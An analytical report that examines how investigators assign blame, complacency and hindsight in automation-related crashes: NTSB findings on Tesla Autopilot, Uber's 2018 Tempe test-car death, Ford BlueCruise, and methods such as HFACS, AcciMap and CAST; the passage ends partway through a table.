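The best argument for HFACS is that without it many investigators would end their inquiry at the operator. Version 8.0 takes them through questions about training, equipment, supervisors and policy. They must also support each code with a written statement based on evidence, and the guide warns that a code is probably wrong if the statement is hard to write. Because all the services use the same list, an equipment fault that is mistaken for one sergeant's carelessness at one base may show up as a pattern across many bases.

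*Human Factors Aviation Mishaps* (Rivero, 2024) describes an Army case in which complacency was one of several findings. After automatic fire on a firing range, a non-commissioned officer put a loaded rifle on the ground with its barrel pointing towards other soldiers. The hot barrel set off a round, which killed one of them. Besides complacency, the investigating board cited an untreated psychiatric disorder, a failure to enforce standards and an unsafe culture on the range. A commander who read those findings could not reasonably think that a warning about complacency would be enough.

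Reason himself later suggested, in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), that investigators might have become too eager to trace accidents to decisions distant from them in time and place. Tight budgets, staff shortages and vague policies exist in most large organisations, including those that have no accidents. If 90% of squadrons are short of staff and the shortage has no effect on safety, about 90% of accidents will still happen in squadrons that are short of staff. HFACS could make this problem worse, because an investigator who has to ask whether any supervisor's "actions or inactions" influenced any part of an accident can nearly always find something. Users of methods such as AcciMap and CAST, which map the links between levels instead of assigning codes, also have to decide where to stop looking.

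Hindsight bias also affects how people judge managers. An officer who cut a day of training two years before a death may have had good reasons and no sign of trouble, but afterward the cut looks reckless. The four questions apply to that officer as much as to the sergeant, although managers usually have more time to act on a warning, as Boeing had with the altimeter fault.

Distance in time is a poor test of which causes to include. The designers of the fuel system may have left out the alarm ten years before the spill, but the connection is easy to establish, because an alarm would probably have made the sergeant look up. It is much harder to show that a budget cut in the same year contributed, because an investigator would need evidence that the money would otherwise have bought a better screen.

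## Tesla Autopilot crashes, 2016 to 2019

The NTSB investigated four crashes between 2016 and 2019 in which a Tesla was using Autopilot and its driver did not react to the danger. Autopilot is Tesla's partial driving automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The NTSB cited the driver's overreliance on automation in every statement of probable cause, but it treated Tesla's design differently from one report to the next.

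### Four crashes and four probable causes

On May 7, 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across a highway in front of a Model S travelling at 74 mph. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Autopilot was not designed to recognise crossing traffic. Tesla had written in its manual that the steering function was for highways with entry and exit ramps, but the software let the driver use it on this road, which had junctions and driveways. The car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes he spent on Autopilot.

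On January 22, 2018, a Model S was following another vehicle in slow freeway traffic in Culver City, California. When that vehicle changed lanes to avoid a parked fire truck, the Tesla accelerated and hit the truck at 31 mph. No one was injured. The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) reports that the car detected the driver's hands on the steering wheel for 78 seconds out of 29 minutes. The driver had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, and he told a police officer that the radio had distracted him. A witness thought he was looking down at a phone or another device. Phone records ruled out calls and texts but could not show whether he was using an app.

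On March 23, 2018, in Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered a Model X out of its lane and into the paved area between the highway and an exit. The car hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, and the driver died. He had previously reported trouble with Autopilot at the same spot. Investigators had data from his phone.

On March 1, 2019, in Delray Beach, Florida, a Model 3 travelling at 69 mph hit a truck crossing its path. Neither the driver nor Autopilot braked, and the driver died (Insurance Journal, *Tesla, Drivers, Regulators All to Blame for Fatal Crash, Says Safety Board*, 2020). The NTSB preliminarily found that the driver's hands were not on the wheel and that he had apparently not steered in the last eight seconds (Levin, *Latest Fatal Tesla Crash Involves Autopilot System*, 2019).

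The table compares the four statements of probable cause. The federal regulator is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for cars.

| | Driver | Tesla's design | Use outside intended conditions | Federal regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Probable cause, with the truck driver's failure to yield: "inattention due to overreliance" | Contributed to the driver's overreliance by permitting long disengagement | The design permitted use against Tesla's guidance | Not mentioned |
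| Culver City, 2018 | Probable cause: no response, due to inattention and overreliance | Probable cause: permitted the driver to disengage | Probable cause: the driver used the system against Tesla's guidance | Not mentioned |
| Mountain View, 2018 | Probable cause: no response, due to overreliance and distraction, "likely" by a phone game | Probable cause: Autopilot steered out of the lane. Contributing factor: ineffective monitoring of the driver | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
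| Delray Beach, 2019 | Probable cause, with the truck driver's failure to yield: "inattention due to overreliance" | Contributing factor: permitted the driver to disengage | Contributing factor: Tesla failed to limit use to the intended conditions | Contributing factor: NHTSA had no method of verifying carmakers' safeguards |

The driver is part of the probable cause in all four crashes. Tesla's design goes from a contributing factor to part of the probable cause at Culver City, is listed first in the statement on Mountain View, and is again a contributing factor at Delray Beach. Some of this variation reflects differences between the crashes. At Mountain View the automation created the danger by steering the car out of its lane, whereas in the other three crashes it failed to respond to another vehicle.

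The Williston and Delray Beach crashes are easier to compare because they were so alike. The NTSB described the two drivers in almost the same words, but in the Delray Beach report it also blamed Tesla directly for failing to restrict where Autopilot worked, and blamed the regulator, NHTSA. In its Williston report of September 2017, it had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and that NHTSA develop a way to verify that they did. The Delray Beach driver died about eighteen months later. The criticism of Tesla and NHTSA therefore depends little on hindsight, because both had received a specific warning about this kind of crash.

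NHTSA could say in its defence that it had closed its investigation of the Williston crash in January 2017 without finding a defect, and that none of the companies it surveyed had designed their emergency braking to handle crossing traffic. But the NTSB argued that Tesla knew about this limitation and still let drivers use Autopilot where traffic crossed. Restricting where Autopilot could be used might not have saved the Delray Beach driver, since the truck would still have pulled out in front of him, but he would at least have been steering the car.

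### What the steering wheel sensor showed

In these investigations, investigators had a record of torque, the turning force that a driver's hands exert on the steering wheel. They had no recording of where the driver was looking, such as investigators later had for the Ford crashes of 2024. In the Williston report, the NTSB called torque a "poor surrogate" for attention, because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. A driver can also watch the road with his hands in his lap.

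The sensor may also miss a light touch. The NTSB says that the weight of a driver's hands is enough to register, but the Culver City driver said he had kept a hand on the wheel with that hand resting on his knee. If so, the car failed to detect it for most of the trip. His memory wasn't reliable, though, since he told investigators he had set the cruise speed to 65 mph and the car's data showed 80.

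At Williston, the car detected the driver's hands for about 1% of the time on Autopilot, and at Culver City for about 4%. At a random moment on Autopilot in either trip, the car would almost certainly not have detected the driver's hands, so the lack of detection just before the crash is weak evidence that those last seconds were unusual. The eight seconds without steering at Delray Beach are weak evidence for the same reason, unless that driver normally kept his hands on the wheel.

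On the Williston trip, the car displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times and detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times. He probably touched the wheel only in response to the warnings. Six of the warnings progressed to a chime, but none to the second, louder chime, so he was alert enough to respond. He was doing what the software required, although Tesla's manual instructed drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times.

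Autopilot required little steering input from drivers. At speeds above 45 mph, the Williston car waited between one and five minutes without detecting torque on the steering wheel before giving its first warning. Tesla shortened these intervals after the crash, but the Culver City car could still go ten minutes without a warning in traffic moving at less than 25 mph. It had detected no torque from its driver for 3 minutes and 41 seconds when it hit the fire truck. A United Nations regulation adopted before the NTSB finished its Williston report would have required a warning after 15 seconds.

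The NTSB treated those 3 minutes and 41 seconds as a sign of overreliance, without comparing them with figures for drivers who did not crash. In 2017 it had complained about the lack of reliable data on how many miles people drove with such systems, and had asked NHTSA to require manufacturers to report those data.

### Inferring a state of mind

The Williston report contains a numbered finding that investigators "could not determine from the available evidence the reason for his inattention". On the next page, in the statement of probable cause, the NTSB attributes it to overreliance. The two statements are consistent only if the first refers to the moment of the crash and the second to the driver's habits. His long hands-off periods suggest that he generally trusted Autopilot too much, but they don't show that this trust, rather than a text message or a daydream, caused his inattention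 as the truck turned. Investigators found no evidence that he was using a device, but their examination of his phone and one laptop was inconclusive because of damage.

An attentive driver could also fail to respond because of overreliance. Someone who sees a truck ahead and wrongly believes the car will brake for it may wait too long. The NTSB found that the driver's pattern of use indicated "a lack of understanding of system limitations", and that he either did not know of Tesla's warnings or did not heed them. As on Asiana flight 214, misunderstanding is hard to distinguish from complacency. But a driver who was watching would probably have braked or steered in the last second or two, even if too late. This driver did neither, so the inference that he was not looking is fairly strong.

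At Culver City, the NTSB inferred inattention from the absence of braking or steering, the driver's statement that he never saw the fire truck, and his "potential" distractions. These are reasonable grounds, but the driver also said that he had noticed the vehicle ahead change lanes, which revealed the fire truck. If he remembered correctly, he was looking ahead at about the right time and failed to take in what was there. Or he may have glimpsed the vehicle moving and then turned his attention back to his food or drink. His memory is little help in deciding between these explanations, since he could not recall whether he was holding a bagel or a coffee mug.

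The case for inattention is stronger at Mountain View, because the phone data identified a specific distraction. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* still calls the phone game only the "likely" source of distraction, since activity on a phone does not show where its owner was looking. The driver had had trouble at the same exit before the crash, which gave him a reason to watch the road closely there, so expecting him to do so does not depend on hindsight. The earlier trouble also makes it harder to argue that he had no idea the car could leave its lane there.

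Mountain View is also the only one of the four crashes for which the NTSB used the word "complacency" in its statement of cause. The NTSB wrote that Tesla's ineffective monitoring had "facilitated the driver's complacency and inattentiveness", attributing the complacency partly to the design.

### Whether an attentive driver could have stopped

At Williston, the NTSB calculated that the Tesla and the truck were in view of each other for up to 10.4 seconds, the time the car took to travel 1,132 feet, and concluded that either driver had time to prevent the crash. But the truck was in the Tesla's path for only part of that time. A witness behind the truck saw the Tesla come over the rise before the truck began its turn. The truck driver had a duty to yield, and the gap in the median was long enough to hold his whole vehicle, so someone watching from the Tesla could reasonably have expected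 him to stop there.

The truck's speed is uncertain because moving it the next day made some of its engine data unavailable. The Tesla hit the truck about 45 feet behind the truck's front end. Given the lane widths, the truck would have entered the Tesla's side of the road about 4.4 seconds before impact at 10 mph, or 2.9 seconds before at 15 mph. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs roughly 400 feet to stop from 74 mph, a distance the Tesla covered in 3.7 seconds. A driver who began reacting only when the truck left the median could therefore have stopped in time if the truck was moving at 10 mph, but not at 15 mph.

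The witness said he had thought the Tesla would need to slow down, but police recorded his interview ten days after the crash, when he already knew how it had ended. An attentive driver might well have eased off when the truck began to move. The NTSB's conclusion is still more likely right than wrong, but by a much smaller margin than 10.4 seconds suggests.

The Culver City driver had 3 to 4 seconds after the fire truck came into view. Assuming 3 seconds, a dry road and the car's recorded acceleration, he could have stopped if he had braked hard within about two seconds. The car's collision warning came 0.49 seconds before impact, too late to help. The signal was present, easy to understand and visible for long enough. It is harder to say whether a reasonable rate of checking would have caught it, because a two- or three-second glance at the radio could have been enough to cause this crash.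 Drivers in slow traffic must often take such glances without crashing. The NTSB's claim that he could have avoided "or mitigated" the collision is safer than a claim that he could have avoided it, since even late braking would have reduced the speed.

### Complacent drivers and the Benavides verdict

On an earnings call in 2018, after the Mountain View crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, rejected the idea that drivers crashed because they thought the car was fully autonomous (Brown, 2018, *Elon Musk Says Tesla Accidents May Result from 'Experienced User' Error*). He said serious accidents almost always involved experienced users, and "the issue is more one of complacency" (quoted in The Drive, *Tesla Sees Autopilot Usage Decrease After High Profile Crashes*).

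The drivers at Williston and Culver City fit this description to some extent. One had bought his car new in 2015, and the other had owned his for about six months and knew that it did not fully drive itself. But experienced users would have most of the crashes even if they crashed less often per mile than newcomers. For example, if they drive 95% of all Autopilot miles and newcomers crash twice as often per mile, experienced users still account for about 90% of the crashes.

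Musk also denied that the problem was a lack of understanding, then said drivers thought they knew more about Autopilot than they did, which is a kind of misunderstanding. He and the NTSB agreed that drivers came to trust the system too much, but the NTSB also asked why the system let them stop paying attention for so long. If nearly every serious accident follows from the same predictable habit, a manufacturer has more reason to design against it.

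In 2025 a federal jury in Miami had to divide fault between Tesla and a driver for a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019. The crash was not part of the four NTSB investigations. According to Insurance Journal (2026), George McGee drove a Model S on Autopilot through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending to look for a dropped phone. The car killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

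The jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla (Washington Legal Foundation, *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). The award against Tesla was $243 million, consisting of $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages (Electrek, 2026). The driver was searching for his phone, so nobody needed to infer inattention from a steering wheel sensor. The jury still held Tesla partly responsible, so clear evidence against a driver doesn't settle whether the design was also at fault.

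The jury used the percentages to divide blame, which the NTSB does not do. They do not measure how much each party caused. If the crash needed both a distracted driver and a system that let him stay distracted, removing either would have prevented it. Jurors also knew that a young woman had died, and outcome bias could have made them harsher towards both Tesla and the driver.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, but Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, so it may not stand. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla, still listed the case as pending in August.

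### The Katy crash of June 2026

On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman, Martha Avila. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a newer Tesla system that, like Autopilot, requires constant supervision. Preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), released on July 15, include data from the car showing that he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator to 100%.

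The pedal data is stronger evidence against a driver than the steering wheel data from the earlier crashes, because it records something he did. If it is accurate, the crash was not a case of a driver failing to catch the automation's mistake. But the data cannot show why he pressed the accelerator. He might have meant to speed up, mistaken it for the brake or lost consciousness with his foot on it. He told police that he had passed out. Investigators also found searches on his phone such as "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. These suggest that he was impatient with the system, but they don't establish what he intended that evening.

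The NTSB wrote that all aspects of the crash remained under investigation, and it has not yet determined a probable cause. After another fatal Tesla crash in Texas, the NTSB (2021) had warned that nobody should draw conclusions about the cause from a preliminary report. Several news outlets drew such conclusions anyway. The Next Web wrote that, according to the NTSB, "the driver, not FSD, caused" the crash, and Fortune (2026) published an Associated Press story suggesting that the software was not to blame.

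Authorities arrested the driver on a manslaughter charge about two weeks before the preliminary findings came out, according to ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026). A court may therefore have to decide whether he is criminally liable, a question that also arose for the safety driver of an Uber test car after a death in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Avila's family is suing him and Tesla. Notebookcheck's *Tesla driver fully pressed accelerator before crash, according to preliminary findings* reported that the NTSB had confirmed the driver was responsible and that investigators were still examining why the car had suddenly accelerated.

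## The Uber test-car death in Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had put one employee, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the software failed. A camera in the car filmed her, so investigators could tell when she looked away from the road. They had no such record for the pilots and Tesla drivers in the earlier crashes.

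### What the software detected

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The software then reclassified her several times. The table comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). "Other" means an unknown object.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | What happened |
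|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | – | – | Vasquez looks down towards the bottom of the centre console. |
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | The software predicts no conflict with the car's path. |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | It predicts that the object will stay still. |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | It again predicts that the object will stay still. |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | It predicts that the object will travel along the next lane. |
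| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Vehicle or other | The classification switches several times, and the prediction switches with it. |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | It predicts that the object will stay still. |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | It predicts that the object will travel along the next lane. |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | The object is partly in the car's lane. The software plans to steer around it. |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | The object is fully in the car's path. The software holds back braking for one second. |
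| about 1 | – | – | Vasquez looks up. |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | An alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 | 39 | – | Vasquez turns the steering wheel. |

The software predicted an object's movement from its type and its past positions. Whenever it reclassified the object, it discarded those positions. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would keep to their lanes, and Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. For about four seconds, Herzberg walked towards the car's lane while the software predicted that she would stay still or move along the adjacent lane.

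By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could stop in time only by braking harder than 0.71 g, the limit Uber had set for the software. In such an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second so that it could rule out a false alarm and the operator could take over. It did not alert her when that second began. Once the second had passed, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, which was no longer possible.

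The Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking might have helped, but they were off whenever Uber's software was driving, because their radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not rank commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but track tests by Thatcham Research in Britain gave similar results.

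### Complacency as a hazard to manage

The NTSB concluded that the crash was probably caused by Vasquez failing to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing factors at Uber: poor procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators and a "lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency". It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

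The statement therefore treats complacency as something Uber should have managed. But one of the numbered findings also describes Vasquez's distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency", which is a claim about her, and the evidence for it is mixed. In a concurring statement, Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, attributed her behavior to having made the same trip 73 times successfully. That may be right, but her account was streaming a television show from 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not simply fade as the trip went on. She may have learned from earlier trips that she rarely had to intervene, or she may have used her phone in any car.

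The criticism of Uber holds either way. A company that treats complacency as a hazard assumes that some operators will stop watching the road, and plans how to detect this and prevent a crash when it happens. Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even these few checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash.

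More frequent checks make an inattentive operator much more likely to be caught. Suppose an operator watches videos on one shift in five, and a supervisor reviews one shift in fifty, chosen at random. The operator has about a two in three chance of going undetected for 100 shifts. If the supervisor reviews one shift in five, that chance is under 2%.

In autumn 2017 Uber had also removed a safeguard, the second employee who sat in the car to note unusual events. The operator took over that job, which let Uber run more cars. After the crash Uber put the second person back and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. These measures can work without anyone deciding whether a particular operator is complacent.

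On the website Visual Expert, Marc Green calls the NTSB's conclusions "highly surprising" because the NTSB accepts that people are very poor at monitoring automation but still makes the operator's failure the probable cause. This is a good objection to expecting Vasquez to stay alert through effort alone. It is weaker against a finding about her phone, because research on vigilance mostly concerns people who are trying to watch, and Vasquez could have obeyed Uber's phone rule just by leaving the phone in her bag.

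### From "unavoidable" to a guilty plea

Planetizen's *Tempe Police Chief* reported that in the first days after the crash, the police chief in Tempe thought it might have been unavoidable. The chief had seen the dashcam video, in which Herzberg seems to emerge from shadow. AZ Bike Law's *uber involved pedestrian fatality* objected that the video probably misrepresented what a human eye could have seen. NTSB investigators later visited the road at the same time of day and agreed that visibility was much better than the video suggested.

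In June 2018 the Tempe police reached the opposite conclusion. They called the crash "entirely avoidable" in their report and calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped about 43 feet short of Herzberg. Assuming hard braking and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, that driver would have had to notice her about 210 feet away. The police knew the outcome both times, so hindsight alone cannot explain why they changed their minds. By June they also had the phone records and the results of their own visibility tests.

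In March 2019 the prosecutor for Yavapai County, which had taken over the case, found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The plea is weak evidence about what she could have seen, because a defendant facing a homicide charge has strong reasons to accept a lesser one.

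### Would an attentive operator have stopped?

A signal was present, because Herzberg was on the road and in a clear line of sight for at least 5.6 seconds.

The evidence that Vasquez could have seen and understood the hazard is good but not perfect. Four nights after the crash, a police officer in dark clothing stood with a bicycle near the same spot. Another officer, driving the Volvo at 5 mph, could see her from 637 feet away. The driver presumably knew that someone would be there and had plenty of time to look. A fairer test would use drivers who expected an empty road and were travelling at 44 mph. But Vasquez needed to see Herzberg from only about a third of that distance, which leaves a wide margin for error. Uber had also trained its operators to look for people crossing outside crosswalks, and Vasquez told investigators that she encountered them routinely.

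The driver had less time to notice Herzberg than the full 5.6 seconds. The NTSB accepted that even an attentive driver might not have seen her until the car left a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact. It calculated that such a driver could have stopped in time by starting to brake fully within the next 1.9 seconds. It seems to have got this figure by subtracting the time the car needs to stop, 2.1 seconds, from the time to impact. But a car that brakes steadily to a halt covers only half the distance it would have covered in the same time at its original speed. At the 0.92 g that the police measured, the Volvo needed about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph, and in the crash it covered its last 70 feet in about 1.1 seconds. The driver therefore had about 2.8 seconds to start braking. Subtracting 1.5 seconds for reaction leaves 1.3 seconds to notice Herzberg.

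Uber's procedures allowed operators to look at a tablet in the car occasionally. An operator who did so at a reasonable rate, say for two seconds in every 20, would have missed all of those 1.3 seconds only about 4% of the time. Vasquez looked down for five seconds and missed all of them. She spent 34% of the time looking down while the car was moving on public roads, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes.

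Unlike the pilots on the Turkish and Asiana flights, Vasquez was subject to a written rule that settles whether her checking was reasonable. Uber prohibited phone use at the wheel and could dismiss operators for it. About 23 minutes before the crash, on her first lap along the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. That lap ended safely, and if the second had too, probably nobody would ever have watched the recording, even though she broke the rule on both.

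An attentive operator would also have had time to act. The NTSB was right to say only that she would "likely" have avoided the crash or made it less severe, because 1.5 seconds is a typical reaction time, not a guaranteed one. The answer to all four questions is yes, and the evidence is stronger here than for either airliner crew.

The evidence does not show how unusual it was for an operator to look down as often as Vasquez did. Uber had 254 operators in Tempe and cameras in its cars, so it could have measured how often the others looked down on uneventful shifts. The NTSB's report contains no such comparison. If many operators spent a third of their time looking down, the case against the company would be considerably stronger, though that would not excuse Vasquez.

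### AcciMap

Investigators who want a systemic analysis, meaning one that explains an accident by design, management and regulation together with the operator's actions, can choose from several methods. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen introduced AcciMap in 1997. In outline, an analyst does the following:

1. List everyone and everything that could have influenced the accident, and arrange them by level, from equipment at the bottom to government at the top.
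2. For each one, write down the decisions, actions or omissions that contributed.
3. Draw arrows from each of these to whatever it influenced.
4. Write recommendations for every level.

In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied AcciMap and seven other methods to the Tempe crash. Their AcciMap has eight levels, 19 actors and 39 decisions, actions and events. They placed the lack of international technical standards for automated vehicles near the top. Further down, they placed the Arizona governor's encouragement of testing, Uber's decision to disable the Volvo's emergency braking, and eight-hour shifts with one driver. They placed the driver watching *The Voice* on her phone near the bottom. The map led to 21 recommendations, which range from new laws on road testing to putting phones in the glovebox.

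A map like this makes it hard to treat the phone as the whole explanation. In *Actor Map and AcciMap*, Stanton and Salmon describe the broader influences as "necessary for the collision to occur". But some of these influences are no more instructive than the train driver's lateness in the ATSB's example. The map includes the location of a homeless shelter, for instance, because Herzberg was apparently walking towards it. The map also doesn't show how much each factor mattered, so a missing standard looks as important as five seconds of not looking at the road.

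Stanton and colleagues worked from a preliminary NTSB report and news stories, and the final report contradicts parts of their map. They wrote that the road had no lighting and recommended better lighting, but five of the six nearby street lights were working. They also wrote that the car's computer had activated the emergency brakes, which did not respond because engineers had disabled them. According to the NTSB, Uber's software held back its own braking, while the Volvo's separate system was switched off. The eight-hour shifts probably explain little, since Vasquez had been driving for only about 45 minutes.

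### CAST

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory). She sees safety as a control problem, in which a controller can be a person, a program, a company or a regulator. Dobbe (2022) writes in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that any controller needs a goal, the ability to act, a way to observe what is happening, and an accurate model of the process it controls. Many accidents happen because the controller's model is wrong.

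Vasquez's supervisors wanted operators to stay off their phones and could dismiss those who did not. But they rarely looked at the footage, so they had little chance of discovering that she wasn't watching the road. Vasquez could see the road and brake at any moment, but the tablet showed only the route and the car's movement, so she could not tell that the software kept changing its classification of Herzberg.

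An analyst using CAST first states what the system must prevent, in this case hitting people. The next step is to draw who controls whom, with instructions going down and feedback coming up. The analyst then asks of each controller which control failed and why its action seemed right at the time. With the NTSB's facts, part of the answer for Tempe could look like this:

| Controller | Control that failed | Why it may have seemed right |
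|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Watching the road and braking | The car had completed more than 70 earlier laps with her. |
| Software designers | Braking as soon as the software detected an emergency | They feared that false alarms would cause violent braking. |
| Uber's engineers | Keeping the Volvo's own emergency brakes on | The two systems could interfere with each other. |
| Uber's managers | Checking that operators watched the road | Nobody had reported Vasquez, and she had received an award for good performance. |
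| Arizona | Reviewing test plans before allowing tests | A person in each car was supposed to take over in an emergency. |

The last column, like Dekker's reconstruction of flight 1951, guards against hindsight but relies partly on conjecture. It can also become a list of excuses. Vasquez's 70 laps may explain why she felt safe, but they do not make it reasonable to watch a show at the wheel.

Stanton and colleagues also published a short CAST analysis of the crash. They found failures at every level, mainly of control "rather than feedback". But the NTSB's later evidence points to failures of feedback at Uber, where supervisors seldom watched the footage they had and the operator got no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact. The written analysis mostly lists failures and seldom explains why a decision seemed right, so it omits much of what distinguishes CAST from a list of faults.

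The team judged AcciMap the best of the eight methods for road crashes, partly because it is easier to use. In the RAC Foundation's version of the study, three experts rated the evidence for AcciMap's consistency as "medium" and gave CAST no rating on consistency. Investigators using either method therefore can't assume that another team would draw the same diagram.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the person blamed similarly protects the technology and the company behind it. Dobbe cites her work in warning that human oversight of AI can leave operators taking the blame for failures they could hardly influence.

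The criminal case partly fits this description because, as Green points out in *Death By Uber 1*, prosecutors charged Vasquez while Uber escaped liability. She had not decided how the software would classify pedestrians, nor had she disabled the Volvo's brakes or removed the second operator. The NTSB, by contrast, criticized Uber, Arizona and federal regulators as well as Vasquez, although it still put her failure first.

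The evidence about the phone fits less well, because it shows that Vasquez had substantial control. She could have stopped the car, and before the trip began she put the phone where she could see it. The show streaming on it probably had much of her attention, because the police reported that she looked down 204 times in 11.8 miles and frequently smirked and laughed. It is not certain that she was watching, since the camera did not show the phone and a streaming record cannot distinguish watching from listening.

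Vasquez told the NTSB that she had been using Uber's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. If she had been using it, Elish's idea would fit the case much better. Uber required operators to record events on the tablet as soon as they safely could, so Vasquez would have taken the blame for doing a task that the company had given her.

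Vasquez and Uber could each probably have prevented the death, Vasquez by watching the road and Uber by leaving the Volvo's automatic emergency braking on, but only Vasquez has a criminal conviction. The moral crumple zone is therefore a more accurate description of who was punished in Tempe than of who could have prevented the death.

### Hindsight about organisations

Moving blame from the operator to managers and regulators does not remove hindsight bias. Landsberg wrote that the crash was "predictable and avoidable" and that only its exact time and place were unforeseeable. He also blamed "automation complacency" for Uber's decision to drop the second operator. Complacency is no easier to prove in a company than in a driver. Uber's managers also had a practical reason for the decision, since the tablet had made it simpler to record events.

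Uber's record before the crash was weak evidence about the risk of a fatal crash, though a manager might have found it reassuring. Since September 2016 its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the test car. The fleet had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. Americans drive very roughly 100 million miles per road death, so Uber could have calculated before the crash that even cars a hundred times as dangerous would have a better than even chance of driving 560,000 miles without killing anyone.

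Some criticisms of Uber rely little on hindsight. The company trained operators to expect people crossing outside crosswalks but did not program the software to expect them. It also knew from its own checks that some operators used phones. Criticism of Uber for disabling the Volvo's automatic braking relies more on hindsight. Uber made the braking work with its own driving system within nine months of the crash, which proves that this was possible, but not that engineers in 2017 should have seen it as urgent.

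Regulators differ in the same way. California already required permits for testing, so Arizona had an example of stricter oversight and chose not to follow it. The case against NHTSA is weaker here than in the Tesla crash at Delray Beach. That crash followed a specific warning, whereas the NTSB first recommended mandatory safety reports from companies testing self-driving cars after Herzberg's death.

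Tempe had built an X-shaped brick path on the median, next to where Herzberg crossed, and had put up signs telling people not to cross there. After the crash, the path seemed to encourage people to cross, and the city replaced it with rocks. But that stretch of road had no recorded pedestrian deaths or injuries in the previous ten years, so a planner who looked at those records in 2017 would have had little reason to remove the path.

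## The Ford BlueCruise crashes, 2024

Two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stopped vehicles in 2024, one in San Antonio on February 24 and the other in Philadelphia on March 3, killing three people in total. A camera in each car recorded where the driver was looking in the last five seconds before the crash, which the NTSB had no record of for the Tesla crashes. The San Antonio driver was looking mostly at a screen. The Philadelphia driver seemed to be looking straight ahead, yet the NTSB concluded that both drivers were complacent.

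BlueCruise, Ford's partial driving automation, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. If the driver looks away from the road for five seconds straight, the car gives a warning, usually a message and a chime. If the driver doesn't look up, the warnings become more urgent and the car eventually brakes. But a glance at the road of only 0.2 seconds restarts the five-second count. A driver could therefore look at the road about 4% of the time, in one short glance every five seconds, and never get a warning.

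### San Antonio: where the driver looked

The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph, or about 110 feet per second. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the stopped Honda for 1,300 feet, about 12 seconds at that speed. The table combines the gaze record with the warnings that the car sent to Ford, and its distances are calculated from the speed.

| Seconds before impact | Distance to the Honda (feet) | Driver's gaze |
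|---|---|---|
| 29 | not yet in view | A warning sounds after at least 5 seconds of looking away. |
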